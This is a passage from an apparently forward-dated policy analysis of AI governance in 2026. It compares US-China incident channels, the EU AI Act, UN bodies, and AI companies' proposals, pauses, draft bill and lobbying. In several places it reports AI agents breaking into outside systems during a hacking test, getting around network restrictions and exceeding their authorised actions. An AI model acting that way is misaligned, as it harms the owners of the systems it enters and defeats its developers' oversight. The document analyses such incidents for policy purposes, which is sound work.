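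The July attack would count under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's, since it did little economic damage. Chan's threshold would keep minor reports out of the channel, but it would also have excluded the most important warning of the year. Triolo's test would catch such near-misses, but it could produce so many alerts that both sides stopped reading them carefully.

For an alert about an attack like July's to work, the company would have to notice what its agents were doing and tell its government. Triolo says both countries first need domestic systems that require the major companies to report serious incidents, but the American guidance of October is voluntary. Washington would then have to decide whether to tell a rival that an American company had lost track of its agents, and how much to reveal about the model. Someone in Beijing would have to receive the message and believe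 it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The United States and the Soviet Union set a useful precedent in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both governments owned their weapons and knew what a missing or damaged one meant, whereas private companies own most of the dangerous AI systems, and a runaway agent can look like an ordinary criminal or a foreign spy. The risk of mistaking an agent for a spy is a strong reason to have a similar channel for AI. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, an early message that nobody had ordered the attack could prevent retaliation,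 provided China believed it.

A channel doesn't help if one side won't answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Triolo thought the AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the relationship could support much more than the September agreement. He thought China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up.

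#### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He had said earlier that talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of biological and cyber weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These topics are close to those Amodei asked the Council to address.

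The presidents then met for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI among other subjects. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* also describes discussion of trade, Iran and farm exports, and new friction over American restrictions on AI chips, which Washington had tightened three days earlier. Reports from the summit describe no separate session in which officials compared testing methods. So the leaders exchanged views on AI in November, which may satisfy the September text, but there is no public evidence that the working talks Bessent described took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

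### Britain and France

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. He said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement because it includes China and India, which are not in the G7, as well as the United States. It also created the Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney suggested as a model for an AI forum. But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain would need a proposal that both Washington and Beijing could accept. They might accept common definitions for incident reports, but they would not accept a regulator.

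Miliband's argument goes further than Britain's own law. The governing Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but had not passed such a law when he spoke. Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which has tested leading models with the developers' cooperation. This testing gives Britain more technical knowledge than most governments have, but the institute has no general power to act on what it finds.

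France held the presidency of the Council in September and put AI on the agenda. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and called for an international framework to regulate the technology. Britain had been wary of earlier French efforts. At the Paris summit of February 2025, it joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. In November 2026, six governments, including France but not Britain, signed the Paris call for common technical standards.

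The French position also has an economic side. Europe's best-known developer of AI models, Mistral, is French, and a framework written in Washington could protect American companies that are already ahead. France can want both stricter rules and less dependence on America, but these aims would conflict if complying with the rules cost Mistral too much.

### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in turning the aim of human control into legal duties. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

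The Commission's code of practice, which companies may use to show that they comply with the Act, requires them to assess four risks: loss of control; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

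The EU can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. That comes close to the blocking power Amodei wants from Congress, and it shows that a government can adopt such a power before everyone agrees on how to measure every risk. The law's main weakness is that it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The internal research model behind most of the July attack would probably have fallen outside the Act's duties. The EU also can't stop a training run in California. It can only bar the resulting model from Europe, which is a much more serious threat to a company that sells widely there than to one that mainly wants the model for its own research.

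### India and countries without frontier companies

India has many users and engineers but no company at the frontier, and its government has been reluctant to restrain a technology it hopes will speed up the country's development. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 listed "innovation over restraint" as a principle, relied on existing laws instead of a new AI act, and proposed a national database of AI incidents. India could therefore join a shared reporting system without changing its general approach. It would be a valuable member because failures that are rare elsewhere may show up there first.

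South Korea has chosen binding rules. A law that took effect in January 2026 places safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law also affects foreign developers that serve Korean users. South Korea's president, who chaired the UN Security Council's AI debate in September 2025, said it was time to "explore new governance structures" for the threats from AI, the Stimson Center reported.

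Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. Australia has a safety institute and is a close American ally, but the new channel runs only between Washington and Beijing. If another American AI agent broke into an Australian hospital's systems, Australia would have to rely on its own investigators, or on OpenAI or the US government to tell it. For most countries, a multilateral incident report like the one Altman proposed would therefore be more useful than the channel governments have agreed to build.

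### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, with no country voting against. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publishes a summary report every year. Governments and others meet once a year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss that report and compare their policies. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

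The panel's mandate requires its reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and asked governments to license frontier AI. The panel can present the evidence for licensing but cannot recommend it. It also cannot compel companies to share information, so it sees much less than the METR employees inside Anthropic.

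The Assembly also restricted both bodies to non-military uses of AI. The agents in July were taking a test of hacking skills that an army would also value, and a government could claim that a similar accident in a military laboratory was outside the panel's mandate. The Security Council could discuss such an accident, but it has no scientific body for AI, and the countries where an accident like this is most likely could veto any measure.

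American support for the panel was also short-lived. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States was isolated, but it has most of the frontier companies, so it can do more to help or hinder the panel than most of the 117 countries that voted in favour. The panel can still be useful without American approval, because its experts can read what American companies and evaluators publish. The panel concluded that July's events offered no assurance of reliable control, which gave countries without their own testing institutes a judgement that came from neither the American government nor a company.

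Those countries can take part in the Dialogue, though it makes no binding decisions. A government could use it to propose a common form for reporting incidents or to ask developers for better disclosure, but would then have to persuade others to adopt the idea elsewhere.

### Requests and outcomes

| What company leaders asked for | What governments had done by early December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
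| Common tests and standards for frontier models | Washington supports sharing best practices and hopes to compare testing methods with China; six governments signed the Paris call | Open, with some support |
| Incident reports between countries | The United States and China agreed on a channel but published no threshold; the EU requires reports from developers | Partly adopted |
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | The 1972 convention already forbids states to make them by any method; Bessent named the spread of such capabilities as a subject for talks with China | No new agreement |
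| An international authority with power over developers | The United States opposes one; China prefers a system centred on the UN | Rejected by Washington |
| A US-led forum that offers access to models | The G7 leaders heard the idea in June; Britain plans to take AI to the G20 | Open |
| Embedded evaluators, required by law | The White House accord provides for external auditors but is voluntary | Voluntary only |
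| Public power to block a dangerous model | The EU can remove a model from its market, and China reviews many services before release; US federal law gives no agency a general power to do so | Adopted in part, outside the United States |
| A waiting period before a new model helps build its successor | Trump opposes anything that would stifle growth; Congress has not acted | Not adopted |
| Limits on how far AI may exceed people | The Sanders–Casar bill would go further but has not passed | Not adopted |
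| A larger role for democratic decision | The UN's Global Dialogue gives every member state a seat but no power to decide | Open |

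## Whether the companies' conduct matches their proposals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct in 2026 matched some of their proposals much better than others. Both companies delayed valuable work for safety reasons and asked Congress for laws that would bind them. They also released new models and spent record sums on lobbying, and Anthropic circulated a bill far weaker than the proposals in its chief executive's essays.

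### Changing positions on binding rules

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for an agency that licenses powerful AI | Promises to pause training if its safeguards fall behind its models |
| 2024 | Opposes SB 1047, a California safety bill | Says the amended bill's benefits probably outweigh its costs |
| 2025 | Asks Washington for relief from state laws; Altman opposes approval before release | Opposes a ten-year ban on state AI laws; endorses California's SB 53 |
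| 2026 | Calls for mandatory national rules and backs four California bills | Drops its promise to pause; asks for a public power to block models; circulates a weaker bill |

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability and revoke licences. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. By September 2026 OpenAI wanted binding rules again and endorsed some state bills it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

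OpenAI has only partly returned to its 2023 position. It now asks for "evaluation gates" before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), but under its June blueprint the developer still decides whether to release the model. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that the company named no federal bill it would support. SB 813, one of the California laws it endorsed, creates a process for approving independent assessors but does not require developers to hire one.

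OpenAI said it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A less flattering explanation is that it was responding to politics. Altman opposed approval when a new administration was hostile to regulation, and OpenAI endorsed binding rules when voters had turned against the industry. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reported that 52% of registered voters in a CNBC survey last autumn wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules. The dates fit both explanations. If the public lost interest while models kept improving, and OpenAI still asked for rules, that would favor the first.

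Anthropic has been more consistent about laws than about its own promises. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, but it dropped that commitment when it replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition makes this understandable, but a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when the company is most tempted to continue.

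Constantin reports that in the weeks before Amodei's November essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under the 2023 approach, a company that crossed such a threshold without the matching safeguards would have had to pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic's leaders could decide for themselves, and they chose a delay.

### What the pauses cost

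OpenAI stopped work several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around its network restrictions, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

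The shelved release was probably the most expensive of these steps, because a better successor to GPT-6 Astra would presumably have sold well. OpenAI had told investors that its growth accelerated after it launched Astra and that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

However, OpenAI was responding to failures that it had to contain anyway. The Federal Trade Commission was demanding information about safety incidents, and by October eight states were suing the company. A developer whose agents keep getting into other people's computers may find pausing less harmful to itself than carrying on. OpenAI's pauses are therefore good evidence that it will stop when something has visibly gone wrong, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a predicted danger.

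Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is better evidence on that point. According to The National, Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

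The transfers may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay, because leading researchers are scarce, while a company that postpones a training run can use many of the same chips to serve customers. Still, Constantin quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up about half its lead. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November, but an embedded evaluator could.

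### The releases that went ahead

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a week before it called for binding rules. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing and only about two months after Claude Opus 5. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day after it signed the White House accord, though it restricted access to the model at first.

By the end of November, Anthropic was holding models back, while Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's performance. Google DeepMind said this the day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

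This conduct doesn't break a promise, because pacing lets companies keep training and releasing models. But it makes pacing hard to distinguish from what the companies would have done anyway. A useful test is whether the time between model generations gets longer. Opus 5.5 provides no evidence that this time had lengthened by September. Anthropic's next model, whose training will start in January at the earliest, will be a fairer test.

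### The bill Anthropic circulated

The strongest evidence against Anthropic is a draft bill that it gave to a few congressional offices and that Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

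Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

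| Subject | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | A court may block it if Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Authorities may block release, internal use or training if the risk to society is unacceptable |
| Assessors | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators |
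| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Federal law is a floor, and states may go further in most areas |
| Pace of AI research | Some provisions on automated research, but no waiting period | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already introduced a tougher bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would license the evaluators and let the government write new rules as AI changes. Anthropic's draft does neither, so Congress would have to pass another law each time the requirements went out of date. That omission is strange for a company that expects AI to transform itself within a year or two.

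Anthropic's defence has some merit. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that the thresholds came from Californian law and that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". The company has reason to worry about abuse, since the Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI similarly thought that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit shutdown powers if they didn't trust the executive to use them responsibly. The draft also improves on the FRONTIER Act in places, such as its rules on company security. A court could halt a lab's internal use of a model as well as its release.

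But fear of a hostile president doesn't explain the thresholds, or why evaluators should certify themselves. The July attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so a government that learned of similar behaviour in a stronger model would have to show that an enormously worse incident was imminent. Cimino conceded that the thresholds probably needed another look. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also said that Anthropic would revise its wording on state laws, which was "not precise enough".

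Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the proposal contradicts Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The two would be consistent if the draft counted as a strong law, but that seems very doubtful.

### The stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The offering and a private sale of shares to companies such as Google and Nvidia together raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic* (2026). The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each, for about $1.9 billion. At the end of the first day, the company was worth roughly $1.3 trillion, not counting shares it has promised to employees.

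Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. That weakens the suspicion that they want the money for themselves, although each would still keep more than $4 billion. The pledge doesn't reduce the financial pressure on the company, which has about $900 billion in computing commitments and had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal nearly 28 years of revenue, so Anthropic has to keep growing very fast, mainly by building better models.

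Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh its public mission against shareholders' profits. This gives Amodei a legal defence if investors complain about a delay, but it doesn't pay for the computers. The prospectus warned investors that AI could advance faster than oversight mechanisms, but such a warning mainly protects the company from lawsuits and doesn't commit it to anything.

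Anthropic's caution has not yet hurt its share price. The shares rose about 8% on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay and called for federal rules. Investors may have thought that the rules would hurt competitors more, or that Congress would never pass them, or they may have been reacting to something else, and one day's price is not enough to tell which. A stronger test of investors' patience will come if a rival releases a much better model while Anthropic is still waiting. OpenAI may soon face the same pressure from investors, as Brockman believes it could be ready to list in 2027.

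### Lobbying and election money

| Who | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.6 million, January to September 2026 | Federal lobbying |
| OpenAI | $3.8 million, January to September 2026 | Federal lobbying |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Midterm campaigns, for light federal regulation |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | Midterm campaigns, for stricter regulation |
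| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | A donation to Leading the Future |
| Meta | $65 million, of which it later withdrew $25 million | Midterm politics |

The lobbying totals are the sum of the half-year figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and the third-quarter filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent at least $50,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, its first year as a registered lobbyist, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). It spent $2.11 million in the same quarter of 2026.

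These sums are still tiny for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 on federal lobbying for every $4,600 of revenue. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes, the filings also don't show which side a company took on a bill. For example, Anthropic lobbied on the AI Overwatch Act, which Amodei wants Congress to pass. OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and on antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, both of which match its public requests. The leaked draft is far more informative about Anthropic's lobbying than the spending totals are.

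Election money is easier to interpret because the groups that spend it choose which candidates to support. One such group, Leading the Future, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and the firm's founders together gave the group $50 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman also helped fund it and later co-wrote the company's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people.

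OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. That is a fair legal distinction, but Greg Brockman is the company's president, and the distinction would matter little to a candidate who lost because of the advertising. Leading the Future's choice of targets weakens another possible defense, that the group wants a single national framework, much as OpenAI long did. It spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety law, in a Democratic primary.

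Brockman had pledged another $25 million but has since told staff that he has no plans to give it, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports, based on internal messages, that employees had pressured him.

On the other side, Anthropic and Amodei both helped to fund Public First, which spent $15 million supporting Bores. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 10 of the 17 candidates Public First backed for Congress won, as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, though many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

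This is the best evidence that Anthropic wants some kind of regulation. A company that only wanted to appear responsible could have stayed out of these races, and Public First helped elect people who may write stricter laws than Anthropic's own draft. The two camps spent comparable amounts in the midterms, which undermines a common complaint, made by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. But both camps got much of their money from people who profit from AI.

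### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. Critics have made this charge since at least July 2023, when sceptics told the Associated Press that rules could help rich companies push out smaller ones (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). People close to the White House repeated it when OpenAI called for mandatory rules in 2026. The critics argue that compliance costs are largely fixed, that large firms can bear them more easily, and that the same firms shape the rules.

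The claim that costs are largely fixed is partly true. A company has to write a safety framework and set up incident reporting whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Other costs grow with the business, because a developer with ten frontier models needs more testing than a developer with one, and embedded evaluators have more to examine at a bigger company. Nobody has published good figures on how much of the cost is fixed.

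If compliance costs are fixed, large firms bear them more easily. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue, at its level in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. Something similar seems to have happened with the EU's 2018 privacy law, after which websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and Google's share of the remaining business grew.

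Congress could exempt the start-up. A House discussion draft in June, which led to the FRONTIER Act, applied its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The start-up would then pay nothing, while a company just over the threshold would spend 4% of its revenue on the $20 million compliance cost. That could hurt a fast-growing challenger, so Congress might phase the duties in. But $20 million is a minor obstacle compared with the billions of dollars that anyone building a frontier model already needs for computing.

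An exemption can still fail in less obvious ways. Hospitals and banks may demand the same certificate from every supplier, including exempt ones. A later Congress may lower the threshold. It would also be unwise to exempt a small company with a dangerous model on the basis of revenue, so the test should include capabilities too.

OpenAI says the rules should not restrict open models. This counts against the idea that it wants to suppress competition, because free models are among its cheapest rivals. However, this position leaves the safety problem of open releases unsolved.

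**The same firms try to shape the rules, but they don't always get what they want.** Anthropic wrote an entire bill. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Much of the industry had wanted the ban. The companies also disagree with one another, as the midterms showed.

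The usual argument about start-ups is sound for rules that apply to everyone but fairly weak for rules that apply only to frontier developers. A better version of the charge is that large companies may get rules too weak to constrain them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that under Amodei's November plan companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reported. Anthropic's October draft fits this version much better than the one about start-ups. If evaluators certify themselves and the developer pays them, the most lenient evaluator will get the most work. If federal law also overrides stricter state rules, the companies gain protection while giving up little.

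Several kinds of evidence would help to decide whether capture is taking place:

- Companies could publish what they spend on compliance under California's and the EU's existing rules, and auditors could check how much of it is fixed.
- Researchers could count how many new developers reach the frontier before and after a law takes effect, and ask those that gave up why they did.
- Lobbying records could list the amendments that a company supported or opposed, as well as the bill numbers.
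- Congress could offer the companies terms that cost them something, such as evaluators chosen by a public body, and see who objects.

The last of these would probably be the most informative, and give results quickly. A company trying to protect itself would welcome the compulsory audit but dispute who picks the auditor.

### Sincere people and good rules

Executives' sincerity does not determine whether their proposals are good, though critics and supporters often judge the proposals by it. If Altman supported incident reporting only to improve OpenAI's reputation before a stock market listing, the reports would still warn other countries about dangerous agents. Self-certified evaluators would be a poor way to prevent loss of control of AI even if everyone at Anthropic sincerely feared it. Sincere people can also write self-serving rules without noticing, because it is easy to believe that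 whatever helps their company helps the world.

Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Nobody else can enforce that promise, so it depends on the company's sincerity and on whether the leaders of a trillion-dollar company would let themselves reach that conclusion. The February change of policy is a reason for doubt, though the delay until January is a reason for some trust.

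A company's motives also help predict what it will do when a strong bill has a real chance of passing. Bullock, who had called the October draft "pretty reasonable", was far harsher on Anthropic after the November essay. He praised the essay but said that the company had used its influence to support exactly one federal bill, which included none of the sensible measures Amodei described. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation.

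Amodei says that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested finding out who is right by having somebody write the bill that the essay describes and having Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. OpenAI could also say whether it supports the bill.
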